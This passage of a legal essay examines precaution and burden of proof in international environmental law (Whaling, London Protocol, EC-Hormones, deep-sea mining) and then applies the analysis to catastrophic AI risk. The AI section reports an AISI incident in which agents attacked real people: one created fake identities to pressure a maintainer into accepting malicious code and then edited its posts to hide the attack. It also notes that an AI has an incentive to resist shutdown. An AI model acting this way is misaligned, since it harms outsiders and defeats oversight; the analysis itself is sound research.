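| Evidence | Claimant must prove harm | State must prove safety | Claimant must prove a disregarded risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm 30% likely, state ignored the survey | Claimant loses | Claimant loses | Claimant wins |
| Harm and safety equally likely, state ignored the survey | Claimant loses | Claimant wins | Claimant wins |
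| Harm and safety equally likely, state studied the risk and took precautions | Claimant loses | Claimant wins | Claimant loses |
| Harm and safety equally likely, nobody can tell whether the state considered the survey | Claimant loses | Claimant wins | Claimant loses |

In the first row, changing what must be proved helps the claimant more than a reversed burden would. In the last row, the adjudicative burden still decides the case and falls on the claimant. A state could exploit this by keeping poor records, unless the court draws an adverse inference from the gaps in them.

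The third row shows what supporters of reversal would dislike about the Chamber's approach, which lets a state that takes reasonable precautions go ahead even though nobody knows whether the activity is safe. That risk may be acceptable for sponges, but it is harder to accept where the harm would be very large and permanent. The claimant would also win less. It would get a declaration and perhaps an order to study the risk, but no compensation unless it could also prove causation. The claim is most useful before the test, because the duty to respond to a risk arises before any harm occurs.

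### Whaling in the Antarctic

Three years after the Seabed opinion, two ICJ judges objected that their colleagues had made a state justify itself in a whaling case. Precaution played very little part in the case. The members of a 1946 convention on whaling had set commercial catch limits at zero from the mid-1980s, but Article VIII of the convention lets a government permit whaling "for purposes of scientific research". From 2005 Japan issued permits for an Antarctic programme called JARPA II, with yearly targets of about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks. Australia sued in 2010, arguing that the research was a cover for commercial whaling.

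In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the ICJ held by twelve votes to four that Japan's permits did not qualify as permits for scientific research, and ordered Japan to revoke them. New Zealand, intervening, argued that governments must grant permits in a "reasonable and precautionary way", so that scientists could kill whales only if no other method would do. The court found no such requirement in the convention. Australia did not claim that the planned catches would harm whale stocks. In *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Owada*, Owada (2014) remarked that Australia had not seriously argued, with credible scientific evidence, that overfishing called for precautionary measures.

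The case therefore shows little about how the ICJ treats uncertain harm, but more about how much explanation the court can demand from a state that authorises an activity. In paragraph 68 the court said it would look to the state that granted the permits "to explain the objective basis for its determination". It would then ask whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its scientific aims.

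#### What Japan could not explain

A judge asked Japan what analysis of non-lethal methods it had done before setting its targets. Japan cited two documents. One was a one-page summary from 1997 of opposing views within the whaling commission's Scientific Committee. The other was an unpublished paper discussing the previous programme, and it dated from 2007, two years after JARPA II began. The court found no evidence that Japan had ever studied whether non-lethal methods were feasible for JARPA II.

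Japan had also roughly doubled its target for minke whales, from 400 to 850. The larger figure depended partly on its choice of a six-year research period, since detecting a change over a shorter time generally takes more whales. In its written pleadings, Japan justified the period by saying it needed at least three data points from each area. At the hearings, it first said the period matched a scheduled review of JARPA II, then withdrew this explanation and cited a different review. Its own expert, the Norwegian professor Lars Walløe, called the six-year period "arbitrary". An expert for Australia testified that a smaller catch could give nearly the same accuracy, and Japan did not refute him.

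The actual catches made the targets harder to defend. Japan took 853 minke whales in the first season but only 103 in 2012–13, and never caught a humpback. It told the court that smaller catches could still produce useful results, which made it unclear why it had needed a target of 850. After taking about 3,600 minke whales, Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, based on data from nine animals.

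The court accepted that poor transparency does not prove that a decision lacked a scientific reason. But it held that the evidence should allow someone to understand why the programme needed so many whales when other sample sizes would have meant killing far fewer. It concluded in paragraph 227 that "the evidence does not establish" that JARPA II's design and implementation were reasonable.

That wording suggests that Japan carried the burden of proof. If Australia had carried it, the court would have had to find that the evidence established the opposite. But three paragraphs earlier, the court had found just that on the most important issue, stating that the target sample sizes "are not reasonable" in relation to the programme's objectives. Given that finding, Australia would have won whichever side carried the burden.

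#### The dissents

*Dissenting Opinion of Judge Abraham* (2014) objected that the majority had treated Japan as if it had to prove itself right, and had counted every doubt against it. Abraham thought Japan deserved a strong presumption of good faith, because the programme had scientific aims and methods and Japan had submitted it for scientific review. In his view, only a manifest mismatch between aims and methods, or a manifestly excessive catch, could rebut that presumption. The majority had found flaws and suspicious circumstances, but "doubts are not proof". He also noted that Walløe's own calculation gave roughly 900 whales.

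Owada made a similar complaint about the size of the catch. He argued that Australia should have had to show, by credible evidence, that JARPA II was not reasonable scientific research. He relied on the ICJ's 2009 judgment on navigation on the San Juan River, in which the court required Costa Rica to provide concrete facts to support its claim that Nicaragua's regulations were unreasonable. He would have demanded conclusive evidence for any suggestion of bad faith.

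Scholars writing on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, argued about the same sentence in paragraph 68. Nelson Coelho read it as inverting the burden of proof. James Harrison agreed that the court had inverted the burden, and accepted that one could criticise it for not explaining why. Coelho replied that the reasons for such a step must be "clear and precise".

The criticism of the court's silence is fair, but an ordinary explanation was available. Article VIII exempts whaling that the convention would otherwise forbid. Japan relied on the exemption, so under the ordinary rule it could be expected to show that its programme qualified. Owada rejected this because he regarded research permits as part of the convention's system, not an exception to it. Abraham agreed that Article VIII creates an exemption but thought that Japan's good faith should still be presumed.

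If the exemption explains the result in *Whaling*, the judgment is of limited use to a state worried about its neighbour's factory. International law has no general ban on factories with an exemption for safe ones, so the state that licenses the factory has no exemption to prove. Greenwood had insisted in *Pulp Mills* that the ordinary burden of proof also applies in environmental cases, and he voted with the majority in *Whaling*. His vote is easier to understand if the judges did not think they were making a new rule.

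The court also demanded less of Japan than New Zealand had wanted to demand of France in 1995. It asked Japan to show what it had considered and why it had chosen its numbers, not to prove something about nature that science could not settle. A government that plans carefully will have records of its reasoning. A court could demand the same of a state accused of disregarding a plausible risk. This would help with the case in the last row of the table, where nobody can tell whether the state considered the survey.

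### The road and the dredging

The ICJ had a chance to do something similar in 2015, when it decided two joined cases about the San Juan River, which runs close to the border between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, in *Certain Activities Carried Out by Nicaragua in the Border Area*. Costa Rica objected to Nicaragua's dredging of the river, while Nicaragua feared that soil from a road Costa Rica had built beside it would wash into the water. Each accused the other of failing to assess the environmental effects.

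The court said that a state must first find out whether its project risks significant harm across the border and, if so, carry out a full environmental impact assessment. Costa Rica said it had made a preliminary assessment of the road but gave the court no evidence of one. The judges then considered the risk themselves and concluded that the road had carried a risk of significant harm, because it ran beside the river for more than 100 kilometres, in places very close to the bank. They also rejected Costa Rica's argument that an emergency excused it from the assessment.

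The ICJ (2015) found that Costa Rica had violated its obligation to carry out an environmental impact assessment but had not breached its substantive environmental obligations. Nicaragua had to prove harm to succeed on the substantive claims. The court found that Costa Rica's road contributed at most about 2 per cent of the river's sediment, and that Nicaragua had not shown that this caused significant damage. Nicaragua's dredging breached neither kind of obligation, because it had not posed a risk of significant harm.

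Costa Rica lost on the assessment partly because it had no documents. It had asserted that it made a preliminary assessment, and the ordinary rule required it to prove that, so the burden was not reversed, although it may look that way. This rule can greatly help a claimant when the disputed fact is something the respondent says it did. Here, Nicaragua did not have to prove that no assessment existed.

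The judgment is less helpful on the plausible-indications threshold. The court did not rest its decision on precaution, and it found that the road carried a risk of significant harm. A claimant with only limited evidence of risk might not have persuaded it. The remedy was also limited. The court treated its declaration of the breach as sufficient satisfaction and did not order Costa Rica to restore the river bank.

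### The climate opinions

Three courts have since given advisory opinions on climate change. ITLOS gave the first in May 2024, at the request of a commission of small island states. It advised that greenhouse gas emissions count as pollution of the marine environment, so states have a duty of due diligence to prevent, reduce and control them. It called the standard of diligence "stringent" because emissions carry a high risk of serious and irreversible harm. The Chamber had said that riskier activities require more care from states that sponsor mining companies, and ITLOS applied the same idea to every state party to the convention.

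ITLOS also extended the Chamber's treatment of precaution. The Law of the Sea Convention does not mention the precautionary approach, but ITLOS found it implicit in the Convention's definition of pollution, which covers substances likely to cause harm as well as those that already have. It advised that a state fails to exercise due diligence if it disregards the risks of an activity or does not adequately account for them, even if there is insufficient evidence of how likely and how severe the harm would be.

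ITLOS acknowledged that damage in one state is hard to trace to emissions from another, but it treated this as separate from whether the duty to prevent pollution applies. It did not set out rules on compensation, because the island states had asked about obligations, not liability. It also did not reverse the burden of proof.

The ICJ followed in July 2025, answering questions from the UN General Assembly. It too described the standard of diligence as stringent, and it used precaution as a guide to what diligence requires. It went further than ITLOS on causation, finding that a state can be responsible for breaking its obligations without proof of damage, but that a state seeking compensation must show a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between the breach and its loss.

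The ICJ divided the causal link into two questions. The first is whether climate change caused a particular event or trend, which science can often answer. The second is how far the resulting damage is attributable to a particular state or group of states, which has to be decided case by case. The judges accepted that the link is more tenuous for climate change than for local pollution, but held that it is not impossible to prove. They thought the legal test flexible enough for climate claims but did not presume causation in the claimant's favour, so an island state that loses a harbour to rising seas would still have to prove both parts.

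These opinions are strong authority for a demanding duty of care, but they give little guidance on how much evidence is needed to trigger it. Scientists broadly agree that emissions warm the climate and that warming does serious damage, so none of the three courts had to decide whether a few disputed studies amounted to plausible indications of a risk. A state that wants to use the threshold against a newer and less understood danger can cite the principle, but no international court has yet shown how it would apply the principle to thin evidence in a contested climate case.

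The Inter-American Court of Human Rights came closest to changing the rules of proof. In a 2017 opinion on the environment and human rights, it required states to act with precaution when there are plausible indications that an activity could cause severe and irreversible environmental damage. In its climate opinion of July 2025, it called for a heightened standard of diligence. It also told states to adapt their rules of evidence so that people harmed by climate change can bring claims, and to take account of which party can obtain the evidence.

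This responds to the argument that a party should not lose because its opponent holds the evidence. But the court was addressing access to justice within states, such as a village's suit against its own government or a company. A national legislature can change the rules for such cases in advance and decide how far to go. The opinion contains no comparable instruction for an international court hearing a dispute between two governments.

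## Where states agreed to reverse the burden

International courts have not reversed the burden of proof because of precaution, but states have several times agreed on rules that stop an activity until someone shows it is acceptable. These rules create an administrative burden of proof and mostly leave the adjudicative one unchanged. They vary widely in who judges the evidence and what happens when it is insufficient.

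### The World Charter for Nature

The broadest reversal appears in the UN General Assembly's *World Charter for Nature* (1982). Under paragraph 11(a), people should avoid activities likely to cause irreversible damage to nature. Paragraph 11(b) requires an "exhaustive examination" before activities likely to pose a significant risk, and their proponents must demonstrate that the expected benefits outweigh the potential damage. Where the potential adverse effects "are not fully understood", the activities should not proceed.

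Paragraph 11(b) contains two tests that can conflict. The first compares a project's benefits with its damage, and the second requires its effects to be fully understood. A dam that would certainly drown a valley might pass the first test, because the damage is understood and the electricity may be worth more. A harmless dam might fail the second because nobody has studied the fish. Read literally, the second test would stop nearly every project, since scientists rarely understand all the effects. It is also close to the reverse of Principle 15, because it makes incomplete knowledge a reason to delay the project.

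Kandala cites the Charter as an explicit reversal of the burden. The wording supports this, but a state could vote for paragraph 11(b) without expecting to cancel any activity. The Charter names no body to hear the proponent's case and sets no penalty for proceeding without making that case. General Assembly resolutions of this kind do not bind states, and paragraph 22 leaves each state to apply the principles through its own institutions, taking full account of its sovereignty over its natural resources.

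### The driftnet moratorium

Seven years later the UN General Assembly applied a similar idea to a single fishing method. Large driftnets hang upright in the open sea, sometimes stretching 48 kilometres or more, and entangle whatever swims into them, including seabirds and marine mammals. More than a thousand vessels were using them. Its *Resolution 44/225 On Large-Scale Pelagic Driftnet Fishing* (1989) recommended moratoria on all such fishing by 30 June 1992. A region could be exempted only if governments took effective conservation measures there, based on "statistically sound analysis" that the interested parties had made jointly.

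Requiring joint analysis made the burden harder to meet. A government with a driftnet fleet could not rely on its own studies, because states that opposed driftnets had to take part. This reduces one drawback of reversing the burden, which is that a party who must prove safety will look for studies that support its case. But it also gave opponents something close to a veto, since they could decline to agree on the analysis.

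In June 1991, scientists met in Sidney, Canada, to review data on large-scale drift-net fishing in the North Pacific. That December, member states noted in the UN General Assembly's *Resolution 46/215 on Large-Scale Pelagic Drift-Net Fishing* (1991) that the scientists had "failed to conclude that this practice has no adverse impact" threatening conservation. They called for a global moratorium on such fishing on the high seas by 31 December 1992. This was six months later than the original date, but fleets were to halve their fishing effort in the meantime, and the new resolution did not repeat the exception for well-managed regions.

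Few official texts come closer to basing a decision on a failure to prove safety. But the Assembly also noted that the evidence had confirmed its earlier concerns, so a moratorium might have passed under the ordinary burden of proof too. The reversal probably mattered most for fisheries that nobody had studied properly, since supporters of a moratorium did not have to prove harm in each ocean separately.

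The resolutions were recommendations, so governments had to enforce them against their own fleets, and not all did so promptly. In *Large-scale pelagic drift-net fishing* (1996), the UN General Assembly was still urging the remaining states to act.

### Radioactive waste in the North-East Atlantic

In 1995 Weeramantry relied on a clause about radioactive waste in the convention on the North-East Atlantic, known as OSPAR. The clause was binding, but it required less than his opinion suggests. Annex II of OSPAR (1992) prohibits dumping low- and intermediate-level radioactive waste. France and the United Kingdom had insisted on keeping the option to resume dumping, as the environment minister Michael Meacher later told the British Parliament (Hansard, 1998). The other states agreed, on conditions.

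Neither country could dump anything for fifteen years from January 1993. If either still wanted the option of dumping after that, it had to report every two years from 1999 to the treaty's Commission, meeting at ministerial level. It had to describe its progress with disposal on land and present the results of studies showing that dumping would not endanger human health, marine life or other uses of the sea.

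The clause did not specify what would happen if the studies were poor. The Commission could end the exception only by a unanimous vote, so either France or the United Kingdom could have prevented that. A government with weak evidence would have faced criticism at a meeting every two years, but it would not automatically have lost the exception.

This arrangement was never tested, because both governments announced in September 1997, before the first safety reports were due, that they would give up the option. The decision in OSPAR (1998) then ended the exception, and the ban became complete in February 1999. The prospect of having to defend the option in public may have contributed to the governments' choice, but no safety study had failed, since ministers had not yet judged any.

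### The London Protocol

The clearest working example is the global treaty on dumping at sea. The original London Convention of 1972 let governments permit the dumping of most wastes, except those on a prohibited list. The *1996 Protocol to the Convention on the Prevention of Marine Pollution* (published by the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office in 2016) reversed this, and requires governments to prohibit the dumping of everything except the wastes listed in Annex 1.

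That list originally had seven categories, among them dredged material, sewage sludge, fish waste and old ships. Anyone who wants to dump something else must first get it onto the list, which takes a two-thirds majority of the states present and voting. States that are unpersuaded can vote against a new waste without having to show that it is dangerous.

A listed waste still needs a permit from a national authority. For example, a port that wants to dump mud dredged from its harbour must describe the mud's contents and show that it has properly considered reuse, recycling and treatment. The authority must refuse the permit if one of these is possible without undue risk or disproportionate cost, or if the port's description is too poor to properly assess the mud's potential effects. The authority should not consider dumping further if there is too little information to determine its likely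 effects.

Missing information about the mud therefore weakens the port's application, but the port does not have to prove that the mud is harmless. Each country sets an upper limit for dangerous substances and may set a lower one. Waste above the upper limit may not go into the sea unless treatment makes it acceptable, waste below the lower limit is of little concern, and waste in between needs closer study. This largely answers Wiener and Rogers's worry about an excessive standard of proof, because the applicant has a standard it can meet.

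The main weakness is that the state where the waste is loaded issues the permit, and that state may itself want the harbour dredged. States must report their permits to the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, but do not need its approval.

A state that takes a case to arbitration would only have to show that the waste was not on the list, or that the authority issued a permit without the required assessment. The Protocol also includes a general duty to take a precautionary approach, but Article 16 lets a state declare when it joins that nobody may take it to arbitration over that duty without its consent. States cannot do the same for the list or the permit rules. Governments were evidently more willing to let arbitrators enforce a precise ban than decide what precaution requires.

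The parties can also shorten the list. In October 2022 they agreed to remove sewage sludge from it, according to Cyprus Shipping News' *Dumping of sewage sludge at sea to be prohibited worldwide* (2022). South Korea and Mexico had proposed the change. Maritime Journal's *Ban enforced on dumping sewage at sea* reports that a worldwide review had found that the practice was already much less common and that there were many regional agreements against it.

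### Impact assessment on the high seas

The newest rules concern activities on the high seas. According to the United Nations, its agreement on marine biodiversity beyond national jurisdiction entered into force on 17 January 2026, and the parties will hold their first conference in January 2027. IISD's *BBNJ Agreement Enters into Force* (2026) reports that the agreement had 83 parties when it took effect. The duty to assess binds those states, but they have had little time to apply it.

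The agreement requires a state to screen a planned activity under its control if the effects may be more than minor or transitory, or if they are unknown or poorly understood. If the screening gives reasonable grounds to believe that the activity may cause substantial pollution or significant and harmful changes, the state must carry out a full assessment and consult the public.

The state then decides for itself whether to authorise the activity. It may do so only once it has determined that it has made all reasonable efforts to ensure the activity can proceed without significant adverse impacts. Other states can comment and raise concerns but cannot refuse permission. In practice, the state has to investigate and explain itself, which is closer to due diligence than to proof of safety.

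Kerbrat and Maljean-Dubois suggest that the growth of positive duties on states has made reversing the burden of proof in court less pressing. That seems right for gathering evidence, but it is less convincing when an honest and thorough assessment is still inconclusive, because the state that wants to proceed then gets the benefit of the doubt.

The table compares how the rules work.

| Rule | What it stops by default | Who must show what | Who judges | If the showing fails |
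|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Charter, paragraph 11(b) | Risky activities with poorly understood effects | Proponents: benefits outweigh potential damage | Nobody named | Activity should not proceed, but the rule is not binding |
| 1989 driftnet resolution | Large-scale driftnet fishing | Interested states jointly: sound analysis supports effective conservation measures | The same states | Moratorium applies, as a recommendation |
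| OSPAR clause | Dumping of radioactive waste | France and the UK: dumping would do no harm | Ministers of the member states | No stated consequence |
| London Protocol | Dumping of any waste without a permit, and of unlisted waste altogether | Applicant: contents, alternatives and likely effects | National authority | Authority refuses the permit |
| High-seas agreement | Authorisation without any required assessment | State in control: reasonable efforts to prevent significant harm | The same state | State may not authorise the activity |

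### EC-Hormones: defending the rule before a tribunal

A government can also act alone by blocking imports of a product until the importer proves it safe. If the exporting country challenges that rule at the World Trade Organization (WTO), the government may itself have to produce the evidence.

From 1989 the European Communities, as the European Union was then known at the WTO, banned imports of meat from cattle treated with growth hormones. Exporters could sell meat from untreated animals, but had no procedure for showing that the treated meat was safe. The United States and Canada challenged the ban on six hormones in *EC-Hormones*. They relied on the WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, which lets each member choose its own level of protection but requires it, under Article 5.1, to base its measures on a risk assessment.

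The panel that first heard the case thought Europe had to justify the ban, partly because it was stricter than the international standards for five of the hormones. In January 1998 the Appellate Body, which heard appeals from WTO panels, disagreed. It held that stricter protection was a right under the agreement, not an exception that a member had to justify. The United States and Canada therefore had to make a prima facie case that the ban broke a particular provision before Europe had to answer.

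Europe gained little from this and lost the dispute. Its opponents had to make a prima facie case that the ban on hormone-treated beef did not rest on a proper risk assessment, but they did not have to prove that the beef was safe. Once they had made that case, Europe had to point to such an assessment. Most of its studies dealt with whether the hormones could cause cancer in general, not whether residues in meat from treated cattle could. One scientist estimated that such meat might give about one woman in a million breast cancer, but he had not based the figure on his own studies of the residues. For one of the six hormones, Europe had no assessment.

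Europe had also argued that the precautionary principle was part of customary international law and should support the ban. The Appellate Body declined to decide the principle's status, but held that precaution could not override the explicit duty to assess risks. It found precaution reflected in parts of the agreement, notably Article 5.7, which lets a member act provisionally when the scientific evidence is insufficient. The member must then seek more evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time. Europe had not relied on Article 5.7 because it did not regard its ban as provisional.

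This seems the right reading of the treaty. Its members had already agreed how far, and under what conditions, uncertainty could justify a trade restriction. If a general principle could excuse a member from Article 5.1, no member would need to meet those conditions. Uruguay later argued along similar lines in *Pulp Mills* that only an explicit clause could reverse the burden, although in this treaty the explicit clause weighed against reversal.

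The decision still allowed governments to be cautious. The Appellate Body accepted that a government could rely on a respected minority of scientists and did not have to show a risk of any minimum size. So a government that makes importers prove safety can probably defend its rule with a modest assessment, if the assessment covers the actual product and the way people use it. If nobody has done the research, the government can act only provisionally, while it looks for answers.

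Europe kept its ban after losing the case, and in 1999 WTO arbitrators allowed the United States to impose sanctions worth $116.8 million a year. Further litigation never settled whether a revised ban was lawful, and in 2009 the two sides agreed on a larger quota for hormone-free beef.

### What the successful cases shared

The rules that ended an activity applied to things an inspector could identify, such as a driftnet of a given length or a barrel of radioactive waste. The Charter's phrase "activities which might have an impact on nature" has no such clear limits, and it is difficult to name a project that it stopped.

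There were also alternatives to the restricted activities. Governments could store radioactive waste on land, cities could treat their sewage, and fishing crews could use other gear, though perhaps less profitably. The London Protocol requires the permitting authority to ask about such alternatives.

Usually only a few states stood to lose from reversing the burden, even when many people were affected. Only two governments wanted to keep the option of dumping radioactive waste in the North-East Atlantic, and sewage dumping was already in decline by 2022. The driftnet fleets were large, and the General Assembly expected its moratorium to have "adverse socio-economic effects" on the communities involved. But most of those effects fell on a handful of states, chiefly in East Asia, and none of their governments forced a vote.

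These are only a few cases, all about the sea and all chosen because they succeeded. States may also reverse the burden once an activity is already declining and they have little to lose from the rule. That would explain the sewage ban and perhaps the end of the radioactive waste option, but not the driftnet case, since the General Assembly reported in 1991 that driftnet fishing was still expanding in some waters.

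### Deep-sea mining as a counterexample

Those features do not seem to be enough, because the members of the International Seabed Authority have not agreed to pause deep-sea mining. The activity is well defined, and no town or fleet depends on it because commercial mining in international waters has not begun. Mines on land already supply the same metals, although governments disagree about whether they will supply enough.

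Support for a moratorium on deep-sea mining is growing. Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025), which reports on UN environmental talks, counted 38 countries in favour of a moratorium, precautionary pause or ban in July 2025. Its *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026) put the figure at 46, including Brazil, Fiji, France and Germany. These countries want no commercial mining until scientists know enough for an informed decision. But the International Seabed Authority has more than 170 members, and others among them complain of delay and want it to finish the mining rules.

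The Law of the Sea Convention already partly reverses the burden of proof, because nobody may mine the international seabed without the approval of the International Seabed Authority. The Authority's members disagree about what an applicant should have to show, and whether anyone should be able to apply yet. The Philippines wants environmental thresholds in place before any mining, and the African states want them to be precautionary and enforceable. The London Protocol cannot supply these thresholds, because it excludes waste arising directly from seabed mining.

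The delay may also have slowed the gathering of evidence. The head of the Authority's technical commission reported in July 2026 that many companies had spent much less on exploration than they had forecast. She also thought many of them needed to explain better how their studies would support future impact assessments. The companies blamed the low spending on the lack of mining rules. They have an interest in blaming the regulator, but their explanation is plausible, because a reversed burden encourages research only if the applicant believes that good results will earn permission. An open-ended pause could leave nobody with a reason to fund the research that scientists need.

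One likely reason states have not agreed on a pause is that it is clear who would lose from one even before mining starts. Companies have held exploration contracts for years, and the states that sponsor them hope for income. The two companies that Nauru and Tonga sponsored are now in proceedings against the Authority before the Seabed Disputes Chamber over how it handles suspected breaches of their contracts. According to Greenpeace International's *Deep sea mining moratorium support surges to 46 countries* (2026), which supports a moratorium, the Authority nevertheless extended the exploration contract of a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company.

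The other cause is that a state can bypass the Authority. The United States never joined the convention and holds that the convention's seabed-mining rules do not bind it. In 2025 The Metals Company announced that its US subsidiary would apply for a permit under US law. The Authority's secretary-general warned that such unilateral action would violate international law. As of November 2026, the company expected a decision from the US ocean agency by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

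Conservation groups had already sued the agency in September for certifying the company's exploration application. They complain that it released no studies of the likely effects for public review (Center for Biological Diversity, *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit*, 2026). Even a perfect rule on proof within the Authority would not have required the US agency to publish such studies. Any treaty that made AI developers prove safety would have the same problem if a state with leading developers stayed outside it.

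The 1988 Antarctic minerals convention, one of Kandala's examples of a reversed burden, never entered into force. In 1991 the Antarctic Treaty states agreed instead to ban mining altogether, and they had no contract holders to buy out or fight in court. Timing may therefore matter as much as the nature of the activity, because states find it easier to reverse the burden or ban an activity before anyone holds a licence and expects to profit from it.

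## Whether catastrophic AI risk makes a stronger case

Companies already sell advanced AI, so the easiest time to reverse the burden of proof has passed. Supporters of reversal therefore have to argue that the danger is more serious than in the environmental cases, or harder for outsiders to check.

### From precaution to a duty to regulate

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), three law professors in Hong Kong, argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges governments to act on AI risk. They begin with two technical problems: how people could keep control of a system more intelligent than they are (the control problem), and how to make a system pursue the goals its makers intended (the alignment problem). A system with almost any goal has a reason to prevent people from switching it off, since it cannot reach the goal once it is off. If both problems remain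 unsolved, humanity may have no chance to correct a mistake.

The legal argument has four steps. First, expert alarm about extinction counts as a threat of serious or irreversible damage. Second, precaution is a general principle of international law that reaches beyond the environment. Third, the principle requires states to act rather than merely permitting them to. Fourth, the right to life makes this a duty that human rights bodies can examine.

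Expert alarm is the weakest basis for reversing the burden of proof, because a court would want to know the experts' reasons. Under the 2011 Seabed opinion, there must be plausible indications of a risk, and how well scientists' concern indicates one depends on the evidence behind it.

Druzin and colleagues argue that precaution applies beyond the environment, citing treaties about chemicals, biotechnology and food safety, and the Rio Declaration, which puts human beings at the centre of its concerns. They also cite authorities against this view, including a World Trade Organization panel that in 2006 knew of no authoritative international decision recognising precaution as a general or customary principle. The treaties show that states have extended precaution one subject at a time, by agreement, which is a poor basis for applying it automatically to a technology that none of those treaties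 covers.

The third step draws on the Seabed opinion and on *Tătar v. Romania* (2009), in which the European Court of Human Rights held that Romania had failed to assess an industrial risk seriously or inform the public. Both are good authorities for a duty to investigate. But the plant in *Tătar* had already spilled cyanide into a river, so no one had to rely on theory to show that it was dangerous.

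The right to life also requires states to protect people from threats, including threats from private companies and natural disasters. This matters for AI because human rights law does not bind the companies directly. But in *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights limited the duty to a "real and immediate risk" to life that the authorities knew or ought to have known about. Druzin and colleagues respond that the UN Human Rights Committee refers to "reasonably foreseeable threats" and considered sea-level rise 10 to 15 years ahead in *Daniel Billy v. Australia*. However, the Committee found no violation of the right to life in that case, partly because Australia still had time to act, and a government could make the same argument about AI.

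Jurisdiction is also a problem, because most of the leading developers are American or Chinese. China has not ratified the covenant that the Committee monitors, the United States denies that the covenant applies outside its territory, and neither accepts individual complaints. The right to life probably binds both countries as customary law, but customary law provides no body to hear complaints, and having such a body was a large part of the appeal of human rights law.

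If every step did succeed, states would have to regulate, but they could do so with inspections, reporting rules or liability, none of which reverses the burden of proof. A claimant who said a government had done too little would still have to prove it.

Druzin and colleagues concede that reversing the burden of proof lacks "sufficient international support", but they think it logical to place the burden on AI developers. They would keep products off the market until developers fully understand the potential adverse effects, including extinction. They support this administrative burden by citing the World Charter for Nature, the OSPAR dumping clause and Weeramantry's dissent, but none of these shows that a court may impose it. The Charter likewise requires that effects be "fully understood", a test that hardly any product could pass.

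A rule about market access might also miss the most dangerous systems, because a company can run its most capable model internally for months without asking to sell it. In August 2026 the US developer Anthropic disclosed a model that its staff used heavily and that was more capable than any it had released, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026).

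### Whether there are plausible indications

Since Druzin and colleagues wrote, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has accidentally produced more direct evidence. In July 2026 it was comparing seven AI models on simulated computer networks, where each model had to find a protected piece of data. AISI had left internet access open and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, to measure the most the models could do.

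UK AISI's *Incident Report* states that AI agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst run, a Mythos 5 agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a volunteer maintainer to approve it. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no real-world harm.

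UK AISI cautioned that a faulty prompt in some runs made the task look impossible without going out of bounds, and that nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. The agents may also have treated the people as part of the exercise. But the faulty prompt cannot fully explain the behaviour, because agents also acted this way in some runs where they had everything they needed.

AISI's researchers then replayed the scenario in simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often concluded that its targets were simulated and gave invalid reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that telling the model the target was a real, unconnected person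 did not lower the attack rate. Anthropic's own study of the transcripts, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

Järviniemi and colleagues got similar results from other developers' models. A September entry in UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made such attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

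Some evidence points the other way. Earlier in the year, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed case of any of four leading models sabotaging safety research. In October, the evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning conduct their makers did not intend. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was correct (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*).

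They thought the risk was low mainly because the models could not yet do enough, a reason that will stop holding as the models improve. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

Whether this evidence amounts to plausible indications depends on the risk. It clearly does for serious cyber harm by agents that exceed their instructions, because a government institute watched such harm nearly happen. For human extinction, the evidence is indirect. The incident shows that a model will deceive and attack strangers to pursue a goal somebody gave it, but one careful volunteer was enough to stop it, so it doesn't show that any model could defeat a determined human effort to do so.

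Even so, the Seabed threshold is low, and a state that hosted a leading developer and ignored these findings would probably fail in its duty. The state could meet that duty without drastic measures, by requiring incident reports, independent testing and monitoring of the models that developers use internally. METR's reviewers judge the present risk low, so the same findings would only weakly support a ban.

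### Harm without a remedy

AI makes the stronger case on the severity of the harm. The International Court of Justice could let Uruguay build its pulp mill at its own risk because a later judgment could deal with the consequences. No court could do that after human extinction. The threat of compensation would not deter a developer either, because there would be no survivors to claim it. If a catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity, any company liable for it would go bankrupt long before it had paid in full.

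The environmental harms were bad but mostly local or slow. The bluefin tuna partly recovered, and a plutonium leak at Mururoa would not have affected most people.

The weakness is that the severity of the harm does little to help the claimant in an AI dispute, because no developer denies that extinction would be terrible. The parties disagree, as they did at Mururoa, about whether the harm could happen, and the claimant cannot point to a substance like plutonium, whose properties both sides accept.

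A claimant might do better to allege a smaller harm, such as an AI-run attack that shuts down hospitals across a region, because the available evidence gives less support to claims of more extreme harm. Such an attack is serious enough for Principle 15, and the July incident is much better evidence for it than for a catastrophe. But hospitals can recover, and meaningful compensation would be possible, so the claim would look more like an ordinary environmental one.

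### Uncertainty without a track record

Engineers can estimate the risk from a dam because other dams have failed. Human extinction has no precedent, so estimates of the extinction risk from AI rely on judgement, and they vary enormously.

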